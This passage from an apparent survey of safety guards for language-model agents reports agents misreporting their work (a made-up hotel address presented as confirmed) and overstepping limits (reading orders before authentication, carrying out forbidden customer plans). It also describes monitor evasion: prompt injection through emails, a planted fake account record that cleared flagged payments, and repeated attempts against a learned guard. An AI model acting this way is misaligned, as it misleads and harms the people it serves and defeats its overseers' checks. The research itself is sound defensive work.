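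Removing SEAT's comparison between answers raised wrong refusals on Vicuna to 41% and 65%. Removing the moving average as well raised them to 93% and 85%, so smoothing prevents many false alarms. SEAT took 29.2 seconds per answer on a mix of mostly harmless prompts, compared with 23.3 for ordinary decoding. The tests covered only single questions, not conversations in which risk might build up over several turns.

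### Predicting where an agent is heading

How an agent's run will end also depends on its surroundings. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Turning on the stove and fetching a parcel are both ordinary actions, and waiting for the ten minutes to pass would be too late to prevent the violation.

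ProbGuard reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. Each combination is an abstract state. ProbGuard counts how often the agent moves from one state to another in recorded runs and turns the counts into probabilities. It adds one to the count of every physically possible move so that moves missing from the recordings don't get probability zero. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one.

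A small invented chain shows the calculation. With the stove on, the agent either leaves the kitchen (20%) or turns the stove off and finishes (80%). If it leaves, it either returns in time (70%) or exceeds the limit (30%). Let $u_K$ and $u_O$ be the probabilities of eventually exceeding the limit from inside and outside the kitchen. Then

$$u_K=0.2\,u_O,\qquad u_O=0.7\,u_K+0.3$$

which gives $u_K\approx0.07$ and $u_O\approx0.35$. If ProbGuard must intervene whenever the risk exceeds 10%, it does nothing while the agent is in the kitchen and acts as soon as it leaves. It can stop the run or add a warning to the agent's prompt.

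Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, using 30 recorded runs per task to build each chain.

| Response to predicted risk | Intervenes when risk exceeds | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 70% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 30% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 10% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
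| Warn | 10% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented nearly all unsafe runs, but also most of the useful work. Warning the agent at that threshold did better on both measures than stopping it at 50%, because the agent could often still complete the task safely after a warning.

The researchers also applied ProbGuard to a driving simulator, whose software does not use a language model. ProbGuard warned of every violation in seven scenarios, up to 38.7 seconds ahead, but at the threshold that produced the 38.7-second warning, it also raised an alarm on every safe run. At the only tested threshold without false alarms, the warnings came 0.01 to 15.8 seconds ahead, and three of the seven came less than a second ahead. The calculation takes about a tenth of a second, so the shortest warning would be useless.

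The predictions also depend on the choice of abstract states. Suppose half of the robot's trips out of the kitchen are to answer the door, with a 2% risk of staying away too long, and the other half are to carry in groceries, with a 50% risk. If the states do not record the errand, ProbGuard estimates a 26% risk for both. With a 30% threshold, it never intervenes, even on the grocery trips. More recordings would make the 26% estimate more precise but would not separate the two errands. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical guarantee does not cover this kind of error.

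Even with suitable states, 30 runs are too few for that guarantee. Estimating the risk to within 0.1 with 95% confidence would take between 185 and 1,016 runs in the driving tests, and a stronger guarantee in the household tests would take at least 530. ProbGuard also does not update its chain during use, so the old probabilities may no longer apply if the developer changes the agent's model or its tasks. They may also no longer apply once the agent receives warnings, because the recorded runs show how it behaves without them.

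## Privacy budgets: small permitted losses that add up

Many of the failures in the last section came from wrong estimates. Differential privacy, a mathematical standard for protecting the people in a dataset, makes it possible to prove a limit on what each generated token reveals. But a text can stay within that limit at every token and still reveal too much, because the small losses add up.

Suppose a hospital wants to share realistic but invented discharge summaries. A language model can write them after reading real ones, but its output might show that a particular patient's record was among them. A method $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $O$ of possible outputs,

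$$P[M(D)\in O]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in O]$$

One record can therefore make an output at most $e^\varepsilon$ times as likely. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the increase is at most 10.5%. A common weaker version adds a small number $\delta$, such as 0.00001, to the right-hand side. Roughly speaking, $\delta$ is the chance that the limit fails.

### A private rule for one token

Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025), in *InvisibleInk*, give the model $B$ prompts, each with one private record, and one more prompt without any. For each prompt, the model gives every possible next token a score, and a higher score means a more likely token. Let $\phi_i$ be the scores with record $i$ and $\phi_{\text{pub}}$ the scores without a record. The system computes how much each record changes the scores, clips every change to between $-C$ and $C$, and averages the results:

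$$\bar\phi=\phi_{\text{pub}}+\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\text{clip}_C(\phi_i-\phi_{\text{pub}})$$

It then draws a token with probability proportional to $e^{\bar\phi/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the temperature.

Replacing one record with an empty text changes each averaged score by at most $C/B$. A token's weight $e^{\bar\phi/\tau}$ then changes by a factor of at most $e^{C/(B\tau)}$, and so does the sum of all the weights. The token's probability is the ratio of the two, so the rule is differentially private with $\varepsilon = 2C/(B\tau)$. With 20 records, $C = 1$ and $\tau = 1$, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The proof uses only the clipping and averaging, so it holds for any language model.

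### Adding up the losses

By the chain rule, the probability of a text is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Changing one record changes each of these probabilities by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$, whatever the prefix, so it changes the probability of a text of $T$ tokens by a factor of at most $e^{T\varepsilon}$. The total privacy loss is therefore at most $T\varepsilon$, a result called basic composition. Like the union bound, it holds however the tokens depend on one another.

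Basic composition assumes that every token reveals as much as the rule permits, always in the same direction. In fact some tokens point towards the record's presence and others against it, so part of the loss cancels out. Advanced composition takes this into account. Except for a small $\delta$, the total is at most

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\delta)}+T\varepsilon(e^\varepsilon-1)$$

The second term limits the average loss, and the first allows for chance variation around it. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, the total for 100 tokens is 10 under basic composition and about 5.9 under advanced composition. For 1,000 tokens, the totals are 100 and about 26. Beyond about 2,100 tokens, the second term is larger than the first, and the total again grows almost in proportion to length.

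The table shows what these totals mean for a patient. It assumes a reader who initially thinks the patient's record is equally likely to have been in the data or not, and shows how confident that reader could become after reading the text, apart from the small allowance for $\delta$. Whether the record was in the data can itself be sensitive, for instance if the hospital treats only one disease.

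| Total $\varepsilon$ | Largest change in the odds | Highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 5.9 | more than 300 times | 99.7% |
| 10 | about 22,000 times | 99.995% |
| 26 | more than 100 billion times | almost 100% |

These are upper limits, and a real attacker may learn much less. But a total of 26 gives the patient practically no assurance, even though each token could raise the attacker's confidence from 50% to at most 52.5%. Each limit also covers only one record, so a patient with three summaries in the data has less protection than the table shows.

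### Making the budget last

InvisibleInk uses less of the privacy budget by clipping only the difference that a record makes to each token's score. Most of a token's score reflects grammar and general knowledge, which the model has without the record. On medical text, the differences varied about a tenth as much as the scores themselves, so a much smaller $C$ was enough. InvisibleInk also chooses a short list of candidate tokens from the public scores alone. This uses none of the privacy budget, because the list doesn't depend on any record.

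Vinod and colleagues measure the loss in a different unit, $\rho$, which adds up exactly over tokens:

$$\rho=\frac{TC^2}{2B^2\tau^2}$$

They convert it to $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ only at the end. For 500 tokens and a total $\varepsilon$ of 10 with $\delta = 0.000001$, the rule can use an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.15 per token. Under basic composition, the total would be about 75, and under advanced composition about 30. The total is lower here only because the accounting is better, as the text is the same in all three cases.

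They used these settings to generate 1,000 discharge summaries with TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. No record contributed to more than one summary, so the total privacy loss for the whole collection was no higher than for a single summary. They measured quality with MAUVE, which compares the distributions of generated and real texts on a scale up to 100%. The summaries scored 72.0% with seven records each and 75.0% with 31. The same model scored 68.6% without any private records, so the records added 3.4 and 6.4 points. With stronger privacy, at a total $\varepsilon$ of 1, the scores were 66.9% and 69.2%, and nearly all of that gain disappeared.

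Under a fixed privacy budget, a longer text allows less privacy loss per token, which pushes the output closer to the public model's. In *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026), Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani measured this effect in PMixED, an earlier system that averages the predictions of several models trained on separate private data. PMixED kept at most 56% of the improvement that private data could bring, and only 1% to 3% when its budget had to cover a million tokens.

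A method can avoid further privacy loss with each token by using its whole privacy budget before generation starts. *EPSVec* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model's internal states when it reads private texts with its states when it reads its own imitations of them. It clips the differences, averages them and adds random noise to produce a direction, or steering vector, for each of four layers. Adding these vectors to the model's internal state at every step makes its output more like the private texts.

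The losses from the four layers still add up, but generating text from the finished vectors adds no further loss, however long the text is. This is because further processing of a differentially private result cannot weaken the guarantee unless it uses the private data again.

On film reviews, EPSVec reached a MAUVE score of 67.8% with a total $\varepsilon$ of 3 and 72.3% with a total of 5. A separate sample of real reviews scored 89.3%. With the same prompt but no steering vectors, the model scored only 28.6%. The two studies used different MAUVE settings, so their scores are not comparable. On reviews of scientific papers, EPSVec reached only 33.0%, compared with 95.8% for real ones. A few fixed directions may capture the style of a film review better than the content of a technical argument.

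### Hidden membership, visible text

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani's system uses a different privacy measure. They select 128 overlapping subsets of the private records, with each record in exactly half of them, and train a model on each subset. They choose one subset at random as the real one, and its model's vote determines the next token. The system adds noise to this vote only where the 128 models disagree.

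They limit how much information each token gives about which selection is real. If that limit is $b$, the total for $T$ tokens is at most $bT$, and an attacker's chance of guessing whether a given record was used is at most

$$\frac12+\sqrt{\frac{bT}{2}}$$

With $b = 2^{-32}$, this is 51.08% after a million tokens. At this setting, the system kept 74% of the improvement from training on the private text. The guarantee is weaker than differential privacy in one respect, because it relies on the selection being random and does not cover every possible dataset.

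The researchers also planted test strings in the data and made the models memorize them. Attackers could not tell whether a string belonged to the real selection, but the system produced it about equally often either way. Although the guarantee kept the string's membership secret, it did not keep the string out of the output, which matters more to an author whose work is in the training data.

### Near access-freeness

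Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed a guarantee for this problem. It compares a model $p$ with a "safe" model that had no access to a copyrighted work $C$. The model is $k$-near access-free if, for every such work, every prompt $x$ and every output $y$,

$$p(y\mid x)\;\le\;2^k\,\text{safe}_C(y\mid x)$$

If the safe model reproduces the work by accident once in $2^{300}$ attempts and $k$ is 20, the protected model reproduces it at most once in $2^{280}$.

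One way to build a protected model is to split the training data into two halves, with each work in only one, and train a model on each half. The protected model gives each output the lower of the two models' probabilities, rescaled so that they sum to 1. Suppose each model outputs a different memorized text half the time, and otherwise the two behave identically. Neither can produce the other's memorized text, so both texts have probability 0 in the protected model. Rescaling doubles the probabilities of the other outputs, so $k$ is 1.

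Vyas and colleagues applied this method token by token to two language models with 350 million parameters each. The average $k$ per token was 0.228, while the average entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the next token is, was 3.225. If every token were close to these averages, the probability of reproducing a given text of $\ell$ tokens would be about

$$2^{0.228\ell}\cdot2^{-3.225\ell}$$

or roughly $2^{-300}$ for 100 tokens. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions will not strictly hold.

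The averages are least reliable for memorized passages. Suppose one model has memorized a passage and gives its next word a probability of 99%, while the safe model gives it 1%. The combined model starts from the lower value, 1%. If the two models' remaining probabilities overlap by another 1%, rescaling raises the memorized word to 50%, which is 50 times its probability under the safe model. After ten such words, the combined model recites the passage about once in 1,000 attempts, compared with once in $10^{20}$ for the safe model, so the permitted factor of 50 per word has grown to a factor of about $10^{17}$.

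*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by fixing the budget for the whole text in advance. The method combines a strong model that may have memorized books with a weaker, safe model trained only on openly licensed text. At each step, the combined distribution stays as close as possible to the strong model's without exceeding a permitted Kullback–Leibler divergence from the safe model's. These divergences add up over the text, so the system can track the total and carry unused budget forward. With an allowance of 1 per token, a system that has used only 4 after ten tokens may use up to 7 on the next. If the strong model seems to have memorized the prompt, such as the opening of a famous novel, the budget is reduced from the start.

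The tests used passages from 16 copyrighted novels, with outputs of up to 200 tokens. At settings that removed at least three-quarters of the strong model's excess copying, text from one pair of models scored 4.0 out of 5 for fluency, compared with 3.0 for the safe model alone. In generated biographies, web sources supported 53% of the claims, compared with 9% for the safe model.

The formal guarantee is weaker than these results suggest, because Kullback–Leibler divergence is an average over possible texts. Suppose the safe model would write a particular 200-token passage with probability $e^{-600}$. A total budget of 200, or 1 per token, would still let the combined model copy that passage about a third of the time. He et al. also describe a version that limits the worst case. For the same reduction in copying, its text was more fluent but less factually accurate.

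### How a protected model can still copy

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that near access-free models can enable verbatim copying. In one construction, the training method stores each work under a description of its ideas, which copyright does not protect. A user who enters the description receives the work word for word. Only one of the two models has stored the work, but on this prompt it gives every other text a probability of zero. As long as the other model gives the work a nonzero probability, rescaling raises the work's probability to 100%. The value of $k$ for this prompt is then so large that the guarantee is meaningless.

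Cohen's second construction works even if $k$ is small for every prompt, because the near access-freeness guarantee covers one prompt at a time and sets no total budget for a user's prompts. Suppose a model answers questions about the bits of a stored book with 0 or 1, and the safe model answers at random. With $k = 0.1$, the protected model can give the right answer 53.6% of the time. Someone who asks about the same bit several thousand times can be almost certain of its value, and can recover the whole book by repeating this for every bit.

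Both constructions are artificial, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in many natural settings. The constructions still show that the definition alone can't guarantee that users will be safe from copying. Cohen proposes differentially private training as an alternative. If no copyrighted work contributes to more than one training item, this bounds the risk for users who would be unlikely to copy a work if the model had never seen it. The bound holds for any number of prompts because training uses the privacy budget only once. But it grows with $e^\varepsilon$ and the number of copyrighted works, so Cohen regards the result as mostly theoretical.

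### A network that recovers too late

Losses can also accumulate when an agent manages a physical system. In a hypothetical example from 2026 that involves no attacker, Lotfi and colleagues describe an agent that schedules capacity on a 5G mobile network. The agent gradually lowers the priority of a part of the network, called a slice, that serves public safety. Every reallocation passes its local check, but together they make the slice miss the recovery window that the rules require.

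As with the spending limit, a guard could keep a running total by subtracting each delay from the time remaining, but it would need reliable delay estimates. A privacy system can use composition theorems to work out how losses combine, whereas the effect of a reallocation depends on network traffic and earlier changes.

Running out of budget is also more serious for the network. A private text generator that runs out can stop or continue with the public model alone, and the patients lose no further privacy. If the scheduling guard only blocks further changes when the time is nearly gone, the public-safety slice keeps its low priority and still misses the deadline. The guard has to act while there is enough time and capacity left to restore the slice.

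## Enforcing ordering rules on customer-service agents

An online shop's agent may read a customer's order only after confirming who the customer is. Reading it before then is a privacy breach. The call can be identical in both cases, so checking the call alone cannot distinguish permitted access from a breach. A guard for this rule needs only a reliable record of what has already happened, not a running total or a forecast.

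Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built Agent-C to enforce such rules. They tested it on tau-bench, a set of retail and airline tasks in which a second language model plays the customer and the agent uses tools to read and change a database. In one task, a customer named Sofia Li wants to return a digital camera. One agent was guarded by DynaGuard, a language model that judges tool calls against a policy written in English. The agent immediately read the order and disclosed its details without confirming her identity.

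### From a written rule to a checked call

The retail policy requires the agent to identify the customer by email address, or by name and postcode, before doing anything else. In Agent-C's rule language, a developer expresses this with a `Before` rule. It names the guarded call, the cases in which the rule applies, the call that must come earlier, and a condition that links the two. Agent-C translates the rule into first-order logic. For every order $o$,

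$$\forall t:\;\mathrm{read}_t(o)\;\Rightarrow\;\exists t'<t:\;\mathrm{find}_{t'}\,\wedge\,\mathrm{out}_{t'}=\mathrm{owner}(o)$$

Here $\mathrm{read}_t(o)$ means call $t$ reads order $o$, $\mathrm{find}_{t'}$ means call $t'$ looks up a customer by email address, and $\mathrm{out}_{t'}$ is the customer number it returns. The last condition stops a customer who has identified herself as Sofia Li from seeing somebody else's order. Other rule forms restrict the arguments of every call to a tool or require calls to follow a certain sequence.

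For each call, Agent-C records the tool, its arguments, its output and selected facts from the database as they stood just before the call. It needs the database facts because earlier calls may not reveal who owns an order. The tools' developers supply small read-only functions that look up these facts.

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C provisionally adds it to the trace and passes the trace and the rules to Z3, a solver that checks whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. If the agent's first call reads Sofia's order, the formulas contradict each other because no earlier look-up exists, and Agent-C rejects the call. If an earlier look-up returned the order's owner, the formulas are consistent and the tool runs. Like a grammar mask, the solver tests whether some continuation of the trace could still satisfy every rule.

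After Agent-C rejects a call, the model has to propose another. With open-weight models, Agent-C works inside the decoder. A grammar fixes the format of the call, and Agent-C checks each argument's type as the model completes it. If the finished call breaks a rule, Agent-C returns to the start of the call and samples again, with a penalty that discourages the same violation. Providers of closed models do not reveal the probabilities of all possible tokens, so with those models Agent-C prompts for a whole new call. If the model still has no acceptable call after a set number of attempts, Agent-C adds an error message to the model's context and the run continues.

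Going back within a call uses fewer tokens than prompting again. On the airline tasks, it cut Qwen3-8B's input tokens by 40% and its output tokens by 54%. Conformance, the share of runs that break no rule, was 100% with both methods.

### Why no completed run breaks a rule

Kamath and colleagues' soundness theorem covers one step. If the trace complies with the rules and Agent-C returns a call, the trace still complies after that call is added. A second theorem extends this by induction to every run that ends normally.

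The invariant is that the trace so far complies. An empty trace does, unless the rules contradict each other. After that, the trace can change in four ways:

- Agent-C adds a call, but only after the solver has found it consistent with the rules.
- It adds an error message, which no rule mentions.
- A tool returns its output. Rules may refer only to the outputs of calls that came before the one they restrict, so a new output cannot make an earlier call unlawful.
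- The run ends, which Agent-C accepts as a normal ending only if the solver finds the finished trace compliant.

The proof doesn't depend on the language model, so the guarantee is the same for a weak model, a strong one, or one that a customer has persuaded to break the rules. The guarantee also holds when Z3 exceeds its two-minute limit, because Agent-C allows a call only if Z3 finds it consistent. At worst, a timeout blocks a legitimate call.

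The restriction on outputs reflects a limit of any such guard, which can block a call but cannot choose what a tool returns. For example, Agent-C could not enforce a ban on retrieving any record that contains a card number, unless a read-only function could check the record first.

### What a monitor can enforce

The authentication rule is a safety property because if an agent looks at an order before authenticating the customer, no later action can undo the violation. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that a monitor limited to halting runs can enforce only safety properties. Basin (2012) notes that these include access rules that depend on history.

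The monitor has to halt every forbidden run without halting any permitted one. If a rule is not a safety property, there is a forbidden run whose every prefix also begins some permitted run. Wherever the monitor halts the forbidden run, it would also halt a permitted run that starts the same way.

Safety properties also suit Agent-C because every prefix of a compliant run is itself compliant, so the agent can always decline to act without breaking a rule. If a rule required the agent to eventually carry out a duty, never acting would break it.

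A shop can also test safety rules on old recordings. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) compile each rule into a finite automaton, which keeps only a current state and updates it after every action. They prove that if the rule is a safety property and its assumptions about the environment hold, checking a complete recording finds a violation if and only if checking step by step would have found one. However, a recording cannot show what the agent would have done after a refusal.

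Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) showed that monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others can enforce more than safety properties. Suppose an agent handling an exchange must either cancel the old item and order the new one, or do neither. A monitor that can only halt the agent might allow the cancellation, and the run might then end before the new order is placed. A stronger monitor could hold the cancellation until the agent places the new order, then release both. This works only if the agent can continue without seeing the result of the cancellation.

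Agent-C uses a milder form of alteration. It discards a forbidden call and lets the model choose another, but does not store calls for later release. Letting the model choose again helps the agent finish its task after a refusal, but does not let Agent-C guarantee more kinds of rules.

### Results on retail and airline tasks

Agent-C raised conformance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. These averages combine 165 ordinary tasks with 34 adversarial ones, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. Without a guard, Claude broke no rule in 93% of runs on ordinary retail tasks, but it conformed in only 23.5% of runs on adversarial retail tasks and carried out the customer's harmful plan in 29.4% (five of 17). With Agent-C, neither model carried out any harmful plan.

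The theorem already implies 100% conformance, so this figure mainly confirms that the software works as intended. Strict enforcement could still have stopped agents from doing their jobs, but Kamath and colleagues report that task success rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Weighting their detailed results by the number of tasks gives lower averages, which rose from about 66% to 69% for Claude and from about 61% to 64% for GPT-5. Either way, success rose by three to five percentage points.

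Part of this gain arises because a run counts as a success only if the agent completes the task without breaking a rule. Preventing a violation can therefore turn a failed run into a successful one. The effect is largest for weak models. Without a guard, Qwen3-32B broke a rule in 62% of ordinary retail runs, so its success rate could not have exceeded 38%.

The researchers used only Qwen3 models to compare Agent-C with two other guards, AgentSpec and an 8-billion-parameter version of DynaGuard. Some of the ProbGuard researchers also created AgentSpec, in which a developer writes rules that consist of a trigger, conditions to check and a response. The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B on ordinary tasks.

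| Guard | Retail conformance | Retail success | Airline conformance | Airline success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

Across all three sizes of Qwen3, with adversarial tasks included, conformance averaged 37.8% without a guard, 73.8% with DynaGuard and 82.3% with AgentSpec. Retail agents succeeded less often with DynaGuard than with no guard, probably because it also blocked legitimate calls. AgentSpec had a slightly higher success rate than Agent-C on airline tasks, but it let through some forbidden flight cancellations.

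The AgentSpec comparison also depends on who wrote the rules. Kamath and colleagues translated the policies into AgentSpec's language themselves, and they note that its rules cannot refer to the state of the shop's database. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* that AgentSpec supports some rules about history and that a determined developer might achieve more with it.

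With Agent-C, Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds on an ordinary task, compared with 333 without a guard, 409 with AgentSpec and 494 with DynaGuard.

### What full conformance leaves open

A run can obey every rule and still do harm. Under the authentication rule above, anyone who knows Sofia Li's email address counts as Sofia Li. An impostor could read the order without breaking the rule, because the shop's policy requires no stronger proof.

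Formal rules can also differ from the policy they represent. On its own, the authentication rule would turn away a customer who gave a name and postcode, even though the policy accepts these. The refund rule is too permissive. In the adversarial task that tests it, a customer demands a refund to a PayPal account instead of the original credit card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to comply even though its instructions contained the policy, but with Agent-C it refused and passed the case to a human.

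The policy also allows refunds to an existing gift card. Agent-C's version of the rule accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card". It doesn't check that the card belongs to the customer, so a refund to a stranger's gift card would satisfy the rule unless the refund tool rejected it.

Writing the rules with a language model does not remove this risk. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the retail policy into Agent-C's language, adding some unnecessary checks. Qwen3-8B then achieved the same conformance and success on ordinary tasks with these rules as with the handwritten ones. But a missing rule can show up on those tasks only if some run would have broken it.

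The proof also assumes the recorded facts are correct. If the look-up tool returns the wrong customer number, the solver will approve access to the wrong person's orders. Agent-C further assumes no other process changes the database during the run. If an order is transferred to another customer between the check and the call, the approval is based on outdated information. Because the rules concern tool calls, an agent that followed them when reading an order can still tell the customer the wrong refund amount.

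### When the trace lacks the evidence

Many ordering rules require somebody's approval before an agent acts, such as by deleting a file or sending money. Kekatos and colleagues tested five such rules on recorded runs from public benchmarks, without running any agents. Four monitoring programs flagged the same 347 of 483 recorded attacks in the STAC collection. One of the four uses an algorithm with a machine-checked proof of correctness, so programming errors are unlikely to explain the results.

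The weak point was the recordings, which came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in emails and other material that an agent reads. None of its 6,899 recorded GPT-4o runs had timestamps. None contained an approval either, so the rule "no payment without approval" flagged every payment. Together the five rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks on GPT-4o, but also 29.3% of all harmless runs and 79.2% of harmless banking runs.

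A rule works better if the recording contains the history that the rule checks. In one pair of banking runs, the agent reads its inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money both times. The recipient's account number appears among the past transactions in the harmless run, but only in the text of an email in the attack. Requiring the recipient to appear in earlier account data reduced false alarms about payments from 44% to 24% of harmless banking runs, but it also reduced detection of attacks from 79.2% to 70.0%.

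But an attacker can write to that history too. The researchers planted one line that looked like an account record and named the attacker as a known payee. This cleared 94% of the banking runs that the rule had flagged. They then changed the rule to trust an account number only if the agent's own look-up had returned it. The planted line no longer cleared any run, and detection and false alarms stayed the same. The new rule would still fail against an attacker who controlled the look-up tool.

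AgentDojo has no approvals because the user writes only one message, at the start. In tau-bench, the customer writes about seven messages per run. Kekatos and colleagues found explicit permission before a change to the database in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded tau-bench runs. Customers gave this permission in their messages, but none of the 26 tools recorded it.

Since Agent-C's rules can refer only to tool calls and database facts, Kamath and colleagues added a tool called `action_confirmed`, which records the customer's approval in the trace. If the agent calls it without asking the customer, the trace contains an approval the customer never gave, and every rule that depends on that approval is still satisfied.

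*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar solver check to skills, which are packages of instructions and tools that agents obtain from outside suppliers. In one recorded run, an agent processed dashcam video for a self-driving car. It used one skill to estimate the camera's motion and another to separate moving objects from the background based on that estimate. The rules required a validation step in between, but the agent skipped it. Each call was valid by itself, and the final output passed its format check even though it relied on an unverified estimate.

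VIGIL translates written specifications into formal rules and raw tool calls into typed events. On 152 labelled runs, it found 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. The solver's decisions are exact, so most of the errors probably arise in translating the specifications and tool calls. VIGIL also relies on a complete record of tool calls and cannot detect actions inside scripts that an agent runs.

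### Guards that learn to judge steps

Learned guards need no formal rules, so they can look for harm that nobody has written a rule against. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can find such harm in runs without any attacker. In one example, an agent looks up a hotel's address, receives an error and then reports a made-up address as confirmed. An ordering rule would not catch this, since the calls are allowed. Agent-C would be well suited to other cases in the benchmark, such as transferring money without first confirming the recipient.

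The main tests used 536 synthetic runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best model at deciding whether a complete run was unsafe, with a macro F1 score of 80, compared with 91 for people. No model scored above 38 at finding the unsafe step and naming the exact type of mistake, even though any step within three of the right one counted as correct.

A guard that works during a run has to judge the run from a prefix. When the researchers cut off each unsafe run just after its first risky action, the best score was 64, and models mistook unsafe prefixes for safe ones more often than the reverse. Six specialized guard models scored 58 or less with their standard prompts. These models might do better after training on this kind of failure.

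Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained StepGuard, a guard with 4 billion parameters, step by step in this way. They generated runs that share a beginning but diverge at one risky step. In one branch the agent takes the unsafe action, and in the others it refuses or finds a safe alternative. They also included harmless runs with the same tools, so that the guard would not learn to treat a tool as dangerous in itself.

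On two benchmarks of attacks through hidden instructions, StepGuard reduced the average attack success rate from about 23% to 5%, while the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell by 2.8 percentage points. On AgentHarm, which tests openly harmful requests, StepGuard reduced a score for malicious behaviour from 22.8 to 3.4, but the completion rate for harmless tasks also fell, from 70.9% to 52.8%.

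In tests on labelled examples, StepGuard correctly classified 78.4% of safe cases and 86.4% of unsafe ones. If it also wrongly blocked 21.6% of safe calls in ordinary use, an agent making 20 harmless calls would almost always have at least one blocked. Success rates fell only slightly on the first two benchmarks, which suggests that everyday calls are easier to judge than the labelled examples, or that agents usually find another way to complete the task.

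Zheng and colleagues state that StepGuard is not a formal safety guarantee. If StepGuard's errors were independent, an attacker with five attempts would get past it at least once about half the time, based on its error rate on unsafe examples. Repeated attempts do not help against Agent-C's authentication rule, because the solver rejects the call until the trace contains the required look-up.

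## Required actions left undone, and plans verified before execution

A guard that checks each proposed call can't catch a necessary call that the agent never proposes. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, use "obligation" to mean a safety-critical action that the agent needed to perform but did not. Their main example involves Rdiffweb, an open-source web application for managing backups. An agent based on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had to add a "remember me" option that keeps users logged in. It changed the login code and stopped after the relevant tests passed. It did nothing forbidden, but it never added a server-side check to reject expired sessions, so anyone with an old session cookie could keep using it after it should have stopped working.

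Human programmers make this mistake too. MITRE's *Insufficient Session Expiration in ikus060/rdiffweb* (2022), an entry in a public list of software vulnerabilities, records the same kind of weakness in Rdiffweb before version 2.5.0.

### How common omissions are

Feng and colleagues measured how often this happens on SusVibes, a set of 186 programming tasks from *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The tasks are built from open-source projects, and each asks for a feature that human programmers first wrote insecurely and later fixed. The task description doesn't mention security. One set of tests checks whether the new feature works, and another checks whether it is secure.

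In the original study, the agent with the most working solutions was based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Its code worked in 57.0% of tasks and was both working and secure in 11.8%. Telling it which type of vulnerability to avoid raised the second figure only to 15.1%. Zhao and colleagues also describe an omission much like the one in Rdiffweb. An agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro read a session's creation time and stored its maximum age, but never compared them.

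Feng and colleagues analysed runs by two newer models, keeping only those that passed the functional tests because SusVibes can assess security only for working code. GPT-5.6-Sol then labelled each insecure run as containing a forbidden action, an unfulfilled obligation or both. The percentages are shares of all the runs that passed the functional tests.

| Share of runs | GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
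|---|---|---|
| Insecure | 80.77% | 75.82% |
| Left an obligation unfulfilled | 56.92% | 45.60% |
| Contained a forbidden action | 30.00% | 33.52% |

Even a guard that caught every forbidden action would have missed more than three-fifths of GLM-5.3's insecure runs.

The two labels are hard to separate in programming. Code that accepts an expired cookie lacks a check, but one could also say the agent wrote insecure code, which a policy might forbid. A human might have divided the cases differently from GPT-5.6-Sol. The tests determine the share of insecure runs, so it does not depend on these labels.

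An obligation is easier to identify when a permitted action creates it. In one scenario the researchers used for training data, an agent decrypts a backup to restore a customer's missing invoices. The agent is allowed to create the decrypted file and needs it until the last recovery step, but must then delete it because later jobs on the same machine could read the financial records it contains.

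### Finding what is missing

To test whether models notice such omissions, Feng and colleagues built ObligationBench from real agent runs on three software benchmarks. Half of its 240 runs have unfulfilled obligations (2.83 on average), and the other half have none. GPT-5.6-Sol selected candidates and drafted the labels, and two experienced engineers corrected them.

Among the 14 existing models tested, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest recall, finding 48.97% of the obligations. It gave a complete and correct list for only 9.17% of the runs that had obligations. Three guard models found at most 5.60%, and Llama Guard 3, one of the three, never reported an obligation. The researchers suggest that training a model to judge an agent's actions does not teach it to notice missing actions.

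Recall was lower when the obligation arose earlier. Across five models, it averaged 42.8% when at most four actions separated the earliest obligation from the end of the run, and 25.5% when more than sixteen did. It also fell from 58.3% for runs with one obligation to 23.6% for runs with five.

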